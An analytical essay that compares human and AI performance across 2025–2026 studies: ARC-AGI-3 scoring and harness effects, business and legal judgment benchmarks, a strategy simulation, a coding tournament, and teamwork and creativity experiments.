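The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo key, and clicks on any cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The AI systems get a prompt that tells them only that they are playing a game and should win.

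The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, its score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)^2,

with an upper limit of 115% for systems that need fewer actions than people. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, as only moves in the game count. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first, and the total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that plays the first three levels perfectly and then gets stuck therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

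Squaring makes a low score hard to interpret. A system gets 25% if it finishes every level of every game but uses twice as many actions as people, or if it plays a quarter of the games perfectly and fails the rest completely.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished it. Many games had six or more finishers. The 100% is therefore a pooled score, not the average person's, on games that the organisers selected because people had beaten them. First Proof has a similar selection effect.

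The baseline *h* for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it also leaves out those who failed. Suppose six of the ten testers finish a five-level game at exactly the baseline pace, and the other four match that pace on the first three levels and then get stuck. The testers' average score would be 76%, not 100%.

The testers were a much broader group than the student finalists or puzzle enthusiasts. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about an AI harness for such games, reports that 486 members of the public took part and were not selected for any skill. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, with at most 30 minutes per game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that testers earned $115 per session plus $5 for each game they completed, and tried about nine games each. If everyone attended one session, that comes to about 4,400 attempts, more than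 three times the number needed to test the 135 final games once. Many of the attempts were probably on games that the organisers later revised or dropped.

Other game benchmarks give weaker evidence of how well people perform. In *VISTA*, the human reference for GameWorld is one computer science graduate student, the less experienced of two who attempted all 170 tasks. *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of games with unstated rules, recruited players through puzzle communities and academic contacts, and encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. It used the human results only to confirm that people could beat the games, so those results can't show how often an ordinary person would.

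### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The human lead on ARC-AGI-3 was almost total in March 2026 but had disappeared by September, at least under one of the two official testing methods.

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | official test at launch | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | official test | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
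| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6's launch score was below 6.7%, the score a system would earn by matching people on the first of five levels and getting no further, even though the first level is supposed to be so easy that random moves occasionally solve it.

Both September scores come from the same model playing the same 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the public site. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction to condense long histories so the model can keep working from them.

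In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), 64 people thought aloud while playing the 25 public games, and the 144 winning runs averaged about 950 actions each. In a game that long, a person who lost their train of thought after every move and had only a page of notes to recover it from would probably play badly too.

The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

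OpenAI had raised the issue before GPT-6 Astra came out. In July, it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

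Some reports then exaggerated how much better the new model was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had earned its score with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%.

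### Which harness gives the fairer comparison with people

There are good reasons to restrict harnesses. ARC Prize tested a harness that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. The harness had supplied human ideas that fitted some games, and the model could not find its own for the rest. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The company's claim about its own product has not been verified.

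These objections are weaker for the Provider Adapter, because it manages the model's memory with general features that OpenAI designed for long conversations of any kind and contains no strategies for these games. The human testers had no scratch pad or code, but they could remember what they had tried and why, so the 99.9% seems a fairer comparison with people than the 62.7%. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes it better for comparing models with each other. The foundation now publishes both scores.

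The harness, the software that runs the model, can change who appears to be ahead. In September 2026, people either led GPT-6 Astra by 37 points or were level with it, depending on whether the harness preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

Companies may have trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model correctly used the benchmark's code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The 25 public games have been available since March 2026, and a developer could generate many more like them. The private games have different mechanics, which limits how much such training would help, and there is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained its models this way.

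### How GPT-6 Astra played, and what it cost

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even on games they eventually won. It now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a model either fails to understand how a game works or understands it and plays about as efficiently as people do.

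In its notes from the games, the model kept track of what it had learned using a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the controls and the next moves, such as extending one coloured bar and then retracting another. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would move, and it checked those predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so the results of that test can't be compared with theirs.

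People still cost less than the model. The best GPT-6 Astra run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid each tester about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for finishing. A group of ten testers would have cost at most about $180 per game, roughly half as much as the model, and at least two of them would have finished the game.

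## Contextual judgment in business, law and strategy

No program can determine whether a café owner should keep her coffee supplier, so researchers comparing human and AI advice on such decisions can't score it automatically, as software does when it checks whether a player has finished a level in ARC-AGI-3. They need other ways to score it.

### Scoring answers without a key

Graders can score answers with a rubric, a set of general scales applied to every answer. For example, they might give some advice to the café owner 4 out of 5 for reasoning and 2 out of 5 for practicality. They can also use a checklist written for a single question, with points such as "considers whether the rival can deliver in December", or rank several answers from best to worst.

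A rubric works for any question, but two graders may have different ideas of good reasoning. They are more likely to agree on a checklist item, such as whether an answer mentions December deliveries. But the checklist's writer has to decide in advance what matters, so an adviser who leaves something out for a good reason loses points.

A simulation doesn't need graders, because it could run the café for a year with each supplier and compare the profits. Its designer would still have to decide how customers react to a price rise and whether a year's profit is the right measure for an owner who plans to sell in the spring.

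Expert graders are expensive and don't always agree. Wang and colleagues brought in a third expert when the correlation between the first two experts' marks fell below about 0.7, where 1 means the marks rose and fell exactly together. Many researchers save money by having an AI model do the grading.

### EuroExec

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest human lead on a judgment task. The study recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 questions about finance, marketing, business and product decisions based on cases they knew first-hand. Each participant also wrote a checklist of 5–10 points that a good answer should cover.

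In one question, the head of a German grocery chain with 2,000 stores has to raise profit margins and increase revenue by 20% in five years. The options are to open 300 stores in Italy, enter Italy through a joint venture, or invest mainly in Germany and try out 40 Italian stores. The question asks for a one-page memo recommending one of them. Although the question doesn't ask for them, the checklist also requires capital spending for each of the five years, broken down by component, and a comparison of labour costs with and without Italy.

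Six frontier models answered every question from a single prompt, without tools or files. Two experts marked each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and each expert took about five hours to mark all six answers to one question. An answer "solved" the question if its average rubric mark was at least 3 out of 5 and it met at least 60% of the checklist, with half credit for points it partly met.

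For 33 of the questions, experts also wrote answers of their own, and two other experts marked these blind.

| Answers by | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, same 33 questions | Rubric mark (33) | Checklist met (33) | Ranked first (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6% |
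| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% | 5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% | 2% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% | 2% |

In the paper's main table, the experts score 92.4% and Claude Fable 5 scores 56.9%, but the experts' score covers 33 questions and the model's covers 413. On the 33 questions both answered, the gap is 53 points instead of 36. Those questions may have been harder than average, or graders may have marked the models more strictly after reading a strong human answer.

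But the human answers had a big advantage, because the people who wrote them had also written the questions and the checklists. An expert who thinks a good memo must break down capital spending by year will include that in her own memo. The marks fit this explanation. The experts led Claude Fable 5 by 40 percentage points on the checklist, but by only 0.29 points out of 5 on the rubric, which is the same for every question. Claude Fable 5's average rubric mark was well above the pass mark of 3, so most of its failures probably came from the checklist.

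Authors also had a reason to write checklists that were hard to guess. The company accepted a question only if five answers from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average. Otherwise the author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. Passing took about 30 attempts on average. An author on the 25th attempt could succeed by thinking of a subtler business problem, or by adding a point that few competent managers would think of. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions in a similar way, but the filtering affects the scores less here because the six tested models did not do it.

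The rankings are better evidence of a real human lead than the checklist scores. Graders ranked the human answer first among seven 74% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. The same graders had marked the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings, but when ranking they could ignore a checklist they thought was silly.

The experts' seniority is also unclear. The company paid them a stipend based on salaries for early-career professionals, which suggests that few were experienced executives. They worked as individuals, so the 92.4% is not a team score.

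### How human and AI graders disagreed

The two people who graded the German grocery memo disagreed sharply on the rubric, where their marks averaged 4.2 and 1.8. Their checklist scores were close, at 2 and 1.5 points out of 8, so the memo failed by either grader's score.

Arnal and colleagues measured such disagreements with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of answers that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For rankings by two human experts, τ was 0.34, which means they agreed on about two pairs out of three, compared with one out of two expected by chance.

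DeepSeek V4-Pro also graded the models' answers. Its rankings had a τ of 0.47 with those of individual experts, which means they put nearly three out of four pairs in the same order. It agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other.

Arnal and colleagues still advise against relying on AI judges. This one exaggerated the differences between models, giving Claude Fable 5 an average of 4.54 where people gave it 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72 where people gave it 3.04. They think this exaggeration produced the higher agreement, but it can't be the whole explanation, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, not on the gaps between their marks. Still, a judge that always put the six models in the same order, without reading the answers, would also agree with people fairly often, since people usually prefer the stronger models. The high τ therefore doesn't show that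 the judge would detect when a weak model gave a good answer.

The AI judge was also stricter than people about checklists. It found that GPT-5.5 had met 51% of the points and Mistral Large 27%, while people put them at 58% and 38%. If the AI judge's marks had counted, more answers would have fallen below the 60% line. Both kinds of grader ranked the six models in the same order overall, so an AI judge may be good enough to show which model is better. Using one to decide whether a model is as good as a professional is riskier, because that depends on where the line is.

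### Back Bay Battery

A simulation avoids disagreements between graders. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At first, traditional batteries bring in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a new technology, bring in the rest.

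Each year the player reads reports on sales, customers and technology, then sets each product's price and sales forecast and divides the research budget among five kinds of improvement to each product. The AI models had to give these decisions as 14 numbers, with an explanation. A program entered the numbers into the simulation and sent the model the results before the next round.

In the game, a player's research budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a $200 million forecast allows up to $6 million. But the player loses the job, and the game ends early, if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year or stay more than 20% short for over three years. Three years of losses in a row also end the game.

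Around the fourth year, foreign competitors cut their prices, and sales of traditional batteries fall. Supercapacitors can more than replace the lost sales, but only after several years of steady research on the features customers want. Investing too much in supercapacitors early uses up the profits needed to fund that research.

Allen and McDonald scored each run on three measures: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. (They left that last amount out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice.) They converted each measure *x* to a scale from 0 to 1,

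(*x* − worst run) / (best run − worst run),

and averaged the three.

The human scores came from 249 second-year MBA students at a top American university, who took a course on innovation between 2018 and 2025. They played alone for one to two hours, and only their first attempt counted. Their average total profit was $62 million, with a standard deviation of about $80 million (calculated from the published standard error), so beating the average student is much easier than beating the best one.

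GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score of any model, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. But the later models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all scored below the student average.

Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in newer models, but release dates don't fully explain it. The o3 and o4-mini versions they tested are both dated 16 April 2025, yet o4-mini beat the students and the larger o3 did not. The weakness may have more to do with how companies train their largest reasoning models.

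The weaker group made good profits from traditional batteries and neglected supercapacitors. In one run, GPT-5 wrote that it was pausing all research on the new technology because results would take too long and the product didn't suit the current market. The weaker group also lost the job earlier in the game, but showed the same bias in an easier version where that couldn't happen. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still scored lower than the lighter models had with the original instructions. The lighter models now spent too much on supercapacitors and lost the job early.

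The instructions named no goal, so players had to work out how to weigh profit against growth. Judged on profit alone, GPT-5 would have looked like a strong manager. The students may also have had a better idea of what the game rewards, because their course covered disruptive technologies. However, o3-mini chose a good balance without the course.

Teaching notes for the simulation are online, and four of the six models could explain how to win when asked about it by name. Allen and McDonald therefore disguised the company, product and customer names and rewrote the introduction. None of the six could give useful advice when asked about the disguised version by its new name. The researchers call the human comparison imperfect because students played at home and some in later years may have used AI. The comparison also doesn't cover 2026 models, because the last runs took place in December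 2025.

### Legal research

In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers did worse than AI on 200 questions about US law. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied the questions, along with reference answers and the sources an answer should cite. Lawyers from one American firm, all experienced in research for clients, had two weeks to answer the questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Vals AI treats their score as that of the average lawyer, so it doesn't measure how well a team would do.

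The AI systems were ChatGPT and three products for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), which answered in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity for 10%.

The lawyers scored 69%, ChatGPT 74%, and the three legal products between 76% and 78%. The legal products' lead over ChatGPT came mostly from their citations. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and Alexi both scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to an Alexi press release on Business Wire.

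The lawyers lost some points because of their style. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits. The reference answer gives the general rule that it does not, and several exceptions. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80–100%. The lawyers cited the definition in the law and one court case, and scored 18%. Vals AI notes that the lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products and more often earned partial credit, which it attributes to their shorter answers. A client might prefer a short answer, but a grader with a list of required elements has to deduct points for missing ones.

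Another question was about California's remedies when "a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that it was about selling securities, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right law. The question didn't specify the kind of broker, but a securities lawyer wouldn't need that detail.

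Lawyers led in four of the ten question categories, and Vals AI thinks these were the categories where context and judgment mattered most. The categories average only 20 questions each, and one, which asks for a survey of the laws of all 50 states, has a single question.

The average margins in the Vals AI report are hard to reconcile with its main result, an overall AI lead of 5–9 points. The AI products did better on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. If the lawyers led on the remaining 25%, the overall AI lead would be about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9). Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, but the 31-point figure is not a reliable measure of how far ahead AI was.

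Critics objected mainly to the choice of AI products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. None of the four companies that LawSites (2025) lists from Vals AI's February report, including Harvey and Thomson Reuters, appears in this one. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part but didn't want its results published. Companies are more likely to withdraw after a bad result, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a whole. Some participants are also Vals AI customers.

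These objections matter less for the comparison with lawyers. ChatGPT beat the lawyers too, although OpenAI could also have withdrawn. A better law firm might have closed a five-point gap, but ChatGPT's models have also improved a lot since July 2025.

### Students' programs against AI-written programs

*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) describes a coding tournament in which people and AI models wrote programs that ran rival delivery companies. Each company has two vehicles and bids for 50 parcels, one at a time. The company that asks for the lowest payment wins the parcel. After the auction, each company has to plan a route to deliver all the parcels it won.

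A good bid depends on what both companies already have to deliver. Suppose one company's van is going from Geneva to Zurich anyway, so an extra parcel on that route would cost it €10 but would cost its rival €200. A program that estimates both costs could bid €190 and make a large profit. It might also accept a loss on an early parcel to get a van into an area where later parcels are likely to come up.

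The human programs came from a 2020 postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university, two years before ChatGPT's release. Students had two to three weeks to write them, alongside their other courses. Danassis and Goel used the top eight programs from the class tournament and four others that had done well against five simple programs by university staff. Four AI models each wrote two programs with each of five prompting methods. All 57 programs, including the five by staff, played each other in 12 tournaments totaling 38,304 matches.

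The averages in this table are calculated from the published win rates. The last column counts the programs that finished above a staff program that makes the same bid for every parcel.

| Programs by | Number | Average win rate | Best win rate | Above the fixed-bid program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 73% | 97% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 67% | 85% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 37% | 61% | 0 |
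| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | 33% | 61% | 0 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 10 | 31% | 71% | 1 |

Students took the first five places. Danassis and Goel emphasise that 33 of the 40 AI programs did worse than the fixed-bid program, but so did four of the 12 student programs. Of GPT-5's programs, 60% did at least as well as the fixed-bid program, close to the students' 67%. GPT-5 was about as good as the average student in this group, and the group probably did better than the whole class would have. The students' clearest lead was at the top, where their best program was much better than GPT-5's. The number of attempts does not explain that gap, since GPT-5 had ten and the students had 12.

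The rules for bugs helped the AI side. Danassis and Goel gave each model error messages until they could find no more bugs, and started again if it couldn't fix one. They didn't fix the student programs, which lost any match in which they crashed. The student program that came fourth lost 105 matches, 69 of them because it crashed.

However, students had weeks to test ideas, while the models mostly wrote their programs in one go and got at most one round of suggestions for improving their strategy. Many early versions ran but did the job badly, for example by winning parcels and never delivering them. Danassis and Goel also asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's code, and the new version came tenth.

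Nobody appears to have rerun the tournament with 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is *OR-License* (2026), which tested 11 newer models, including Grok 4.6, on planning and scheduling tasks from the same broad field, operations research. When a model produced a usable solution, its quality averaged 97–101% of a human expert's. But the models produced one only 45–88% of the time, and all 11 scored below the expert once these failures were counted. The expert's own solutions define the 100% level, so the human score is automatically perfect.

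*Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) is more favourable to AI. AI agents wrote scheduling programs that found better solutions than the best published ones for three families of problems. The researchers chose problems with a lot of structure to exploit, which suits the agents, and the agents faced no rival bidders. Even so, agents that can test and rewrite their own code for hours would probably do much better in the EPFL tournament than programs written from a single prompt in 2025.

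### What goes with a human lead

| Study | Date of AI answers | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroExec | 2026 | authors of the questions | people far ahead |
| Back Bay Battery | August–December 2025 | 249 MBA students, each alone | average student ahead of GPT-5, behind o3-mini |
| Vals AI | July 2025 | lawyers from one firm | AI ahead by 5–9 points |
| Coding tournament | 2025 | 12 selected student programs | best students ahead, average close to GPT-5 |

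People seem to do better when the answer depends on something the question leaves out. The lawyers knew what kind of broker the California question meant, and EuroExec relied on knowledge of what a supervisory board would want to read. AI did better when it could look up the answer in a statute or court ruling, as in most of the legal test.

Other features explain less. Experts graded both EuroExec and the legal test, but the results were opposite. Feedback in every round doesn't reliably help AI, since GPT-5 and o3-mini got the same kind of feedback in Back Bay Battery and only o3-mini beat the students.

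People did best where they knew most about how the graders would mark, and that explanation fits the evidence almost as well. EuroExec used checklists that its creators had written, and the MBA students' course had covered the kind of problem in the simulation. The lawyers, who saw only the questions, lost points for leaving out things that the model answers included. In the coding tournament, the students' main advantage was probably time.

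Four studies can't settle which explanation is right, because they differ in so many ways. Suppose each study had a clear winner, and some feature, such as the length of the answers, was unrelated to who won and equally likely to be present or absent in each study. That feature would still match all four results one time in 16. With ten such features, the chance that at least one matches by luck is 1 − (15/16)^10, or 48%.

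None of the four studies was designed to test a human team, so they also can't show whether discussion improves judgment. EuroExec would be the easiest to extend. Its organisers could give the same 33 questions to experts who had never seen the checklists, working alone or in groups of three. If these experts still solved about 90%, the human lead would be real, but if they solved about 40%, like Claude Fable 5, most of the lead came from knowing the checklist.

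## Coordination and idea generation in groups

In direct comparisons, human teams did far better than AI teams in a cooperative video game but far worse at proposing solutions to open problems.

### The rope game

In a November 2026 experiment with Skillprint's cooperative game, human-only teams won 84% of their 25 games, while AI-only teams won 14% of their 800. A virtual rope connects the players, who have to coordinate their movements to get past obstacles and reach the finish. The AI models included Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.

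The gap is too large for the small human sample to explain. If 84% means 21 wins out of 25, the human teams' long-run win rate could be between about 65% and 94%, and the AI teams' between about 12% and 17%. These ranges assume that the games were independent, and would be wider if the same few people played many of the 25 games and improved with practice. Skillprint does not report how many people took part.

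The game has eight levels, so the gap in win rates may overstate the difference in skill. If a win means passing all eight and they are equally hard, the human teams passed each level about 98% of the time and the AI teams about 78%. A team with a 78% pass rate can coordinate to some extent, but it rarely passes eight levels in a row.

The 14% is also an average over teams of different strength, and Skillprint doesn't publish results for each pairing. The best AI team may have been much closer to the human teams than the average suggests. In an extreme case, if one of the six possible pairs of the four models won 84% of its games and the other five pairs never won, the average would still be 14%. AI win rates also fell as teams grew from two agents to three and four. The press release doesn't give the sizes of the human-only teams, and comparing human pairs with AI groups of four would favour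 the humans.

Skillprint sells an evaluation platform, and in August it also launched a service that turns people's gameplay into data for AI labs and other buyers (Skillprint, 2026). A large human lead in cooperation could help it sell both.

### Weak teamwork or slow play

The AI teams may have lost because the models were bad at the game, whoever they played with. In Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the researcher Togelius and his colleagues argue that AI models are still far from matching human players. They propose a test in which a model must win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store without training on them, in about the time a person would need.

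GPT-6 Astra matched people in ARC-AGI-3, but those games wait for the player to act. In a platform game that keeps running, a model that takes several seconds to choose each move would fall off ledges even if it understood its teammates well. Skillprint doesn't describe how the models saw the screen or whether the game waited for them.

Speed alone can decide whether humans or AI players do better in a cooperative game. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, by Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, compared 62 human pairs with pairs of AI players in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks work against the clock to make and deliver onion soup. The AI pairs delivered more soups when they could act on every frame, but the difference disappeared when the researchers slowed the same AI players to human pace.

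These AI players were trained specifically for Overcooked by playing with copies of themselves, so their scores don't show how a general model such as GPT-6 Astra would do. But the experiment does show why Skillprint's result needs a control for speed. The company could pause the game while the models choose their moves. It could also have each model play a one-player version. If a model failed there too, its problem would be with platform games rather than teamwork.

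### A teammate who causes trouble

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, built this kind of control into a benchmark of 240 tasks drawn from accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and recorded negotiations. Each model did a task first alone with all the relevant information, then in a team with a cooperative teammate, and finally in a team with a teammate who caused a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or by becoming upset and withdrawing. Only tasks that a model could solve alone counted towards its score.

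The troublesome teammate was a script with fixed lines. AI judges classified the model's latest message, for example as a challenge or as agreement, and the label determined the script's next line. Every model therefore faced the same pressure. A program checked the final result.

The 18 models scored between 65% and 98% with a cooperative teammate, and 20 to 47 points lower when the teammate caused trouble. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 with more reasoning effort.

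The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests that involved unsafe requests or misconduct by a teammate. They did worse when they had to notice that someone needed help. In one task, a supplier announced a 9% price rise from Monday, and a colleague on leave had an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving the team £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times and protected only its own orders.

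The models' performance dropped most in negotiations. The five models found the best split of resources every time when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, and 84% of the time with a cooperative teammate. When the teammate pushed for a worse split and threatened to leave, the models reached the best one 14% of the time.

Some of these may not have been failures. In one task, two groups of campers had to divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points to the two groups together, but accepted one worth 37 when the other group's leader threatened to walk away. If failing to agree is worth zero, refusing is worth 39 × (1 − *q*) on average, where *q* is the chance that the leader really leaves. Accepting 37 is therefore better whenever *q* is above about 5%. The benchmark gives zero points for accepting, although the deals that the models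 made under pressure reached 95% of the best joint total on average. Always giving in teaches teammates that threats work, but a one-off negotiation doesn't measure that effect.

Wu and colleagues did not test people on the benchmark, so the drop of 20 to 47 points is not evidence that people do better than models. They argue that a person would know the conflict was only a test and how to get the best score. But models may also recognise a test, and psychologists have long hidden the purpose of experiments from participants to avoid this problem. People could do at least the text-based negotiations with the same scripted teammate.

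The researchers instead compared the models with earlier studies of people in similar situations, available for six of the tasks. On three of the six, every model that could do the task alone succeeded in every run, beating the people in the original study. In another task, team members each held some of the clues to who had caused a car crash. Human groups found the right driver 93% of the time. All five flagship models did so in every run when their teammates cooperated, but when one teammate went quiet, the models in the benchmark found the driver only 20% of the time. The 93% doesn't include groups with a quiet member, so nobody knows how often people would have succeeded with one.

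People also did poorly at the negotiations. Thirteen of the tasks came from recorded negotiations between people, and only one of the 13 human pairs reached the best joint deal. The flagship models reached it in 24% of their runs on these tasks. With so few human pairs, the data are compatible with a long-run human rate anywhere between 1% and 33%, so the two sides may be equally good. The people were also bargaining for their own points, while the models' scores depended on the joint total.

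### Teams of agents and their best member

An AI team can also fail without a difficult member if the agents don't listen to the one who knows the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had groups of four models discuss each question for four rounds without assigned roles, then took a majority vote. They used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their "expert".

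The expert in this calculation is whichever member was right on each question, so the figure is a pooled score, not the score of a single model.

| Questions | Team | Team told who is best on each question | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
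| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the teams scored only 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model, a gap that could easily be chance on 100 questions. On the fifth, mathematics, the team scored about 10 points below its best member. This is the opposite of the "truth wins" pattern that psychologists found in human groups.

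Pappu and colleagues conclude that the shortfall of up to 41.1% persists even when teams are told who the expert is, but they calculated that figure for teams that were not told. For teams that were, the shortfall works out to about 4% to 24%, and these teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers picked the expert for each question using the models' actual results, which a real team would not have.

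A second set of tests, which used exercises from research on human teams, gives stronger evidence that AI teams dilute expertise. In one exercise, four agents ranked 15 items by their importance for the survival of a crew stranded on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's ranking had 79% more error than that agent's own when the others did not know which agent was the expert, and 82% more when they did. The agents in these tests were small models from 2024, so frontier models might do better.

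The transcripts suggest why telling the agents didn't help. The agents often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and everyone else's, and teams that compromised more did worse. Suppose the expert in a team of four correctly ranks an item 13th and the other three rank it 5th. The average is 7th, six places off. In a team of eight where the other seven rank it 5th, the average is 6th, seven places off. In the study, larger teams did fall further behind their expert.

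Averaging also limits the harm one bad agent can do. If three agents correctly rank an item 13th and a saboteur ranks it first, the average is 10th, so the team is off by three places instead of 12. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's results got only slightly worse.

This experiment included no people, so the claim that human teams would have used their expert better comes from older studies. In those studies, groups matched their best member when they knew who it was. When they didn't, they usually did better than the average member but worse than the best, much like the AI teams.

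### One good idea

People have no clear lead in generating ideas either. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave six problems to 114 human teams of three or six members and to AI teams of the same sizes. Two problems were social (plastic waste and unequal education), two were about business (supply chains and staff turnover), and two were deliberately odd, such as how to respond to a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The human teams had 12 minutes per problem and submitted one idea for each. The AI teams used GPT-4.1, o3, or a mixture that included DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

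Five trained human judges scored each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them, so an idea needed both qualities to score well.

| | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 341 | 4,541 |
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Creativity (novelty × usefulness) | 0.151 | 0.297 |
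| Average creativity of the top 5% of ideas | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Best single idea | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Hu and colleagues express the gap in creativity as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

*d* = (0.297 − 0.151) / 0.097 ≈ 1.5.

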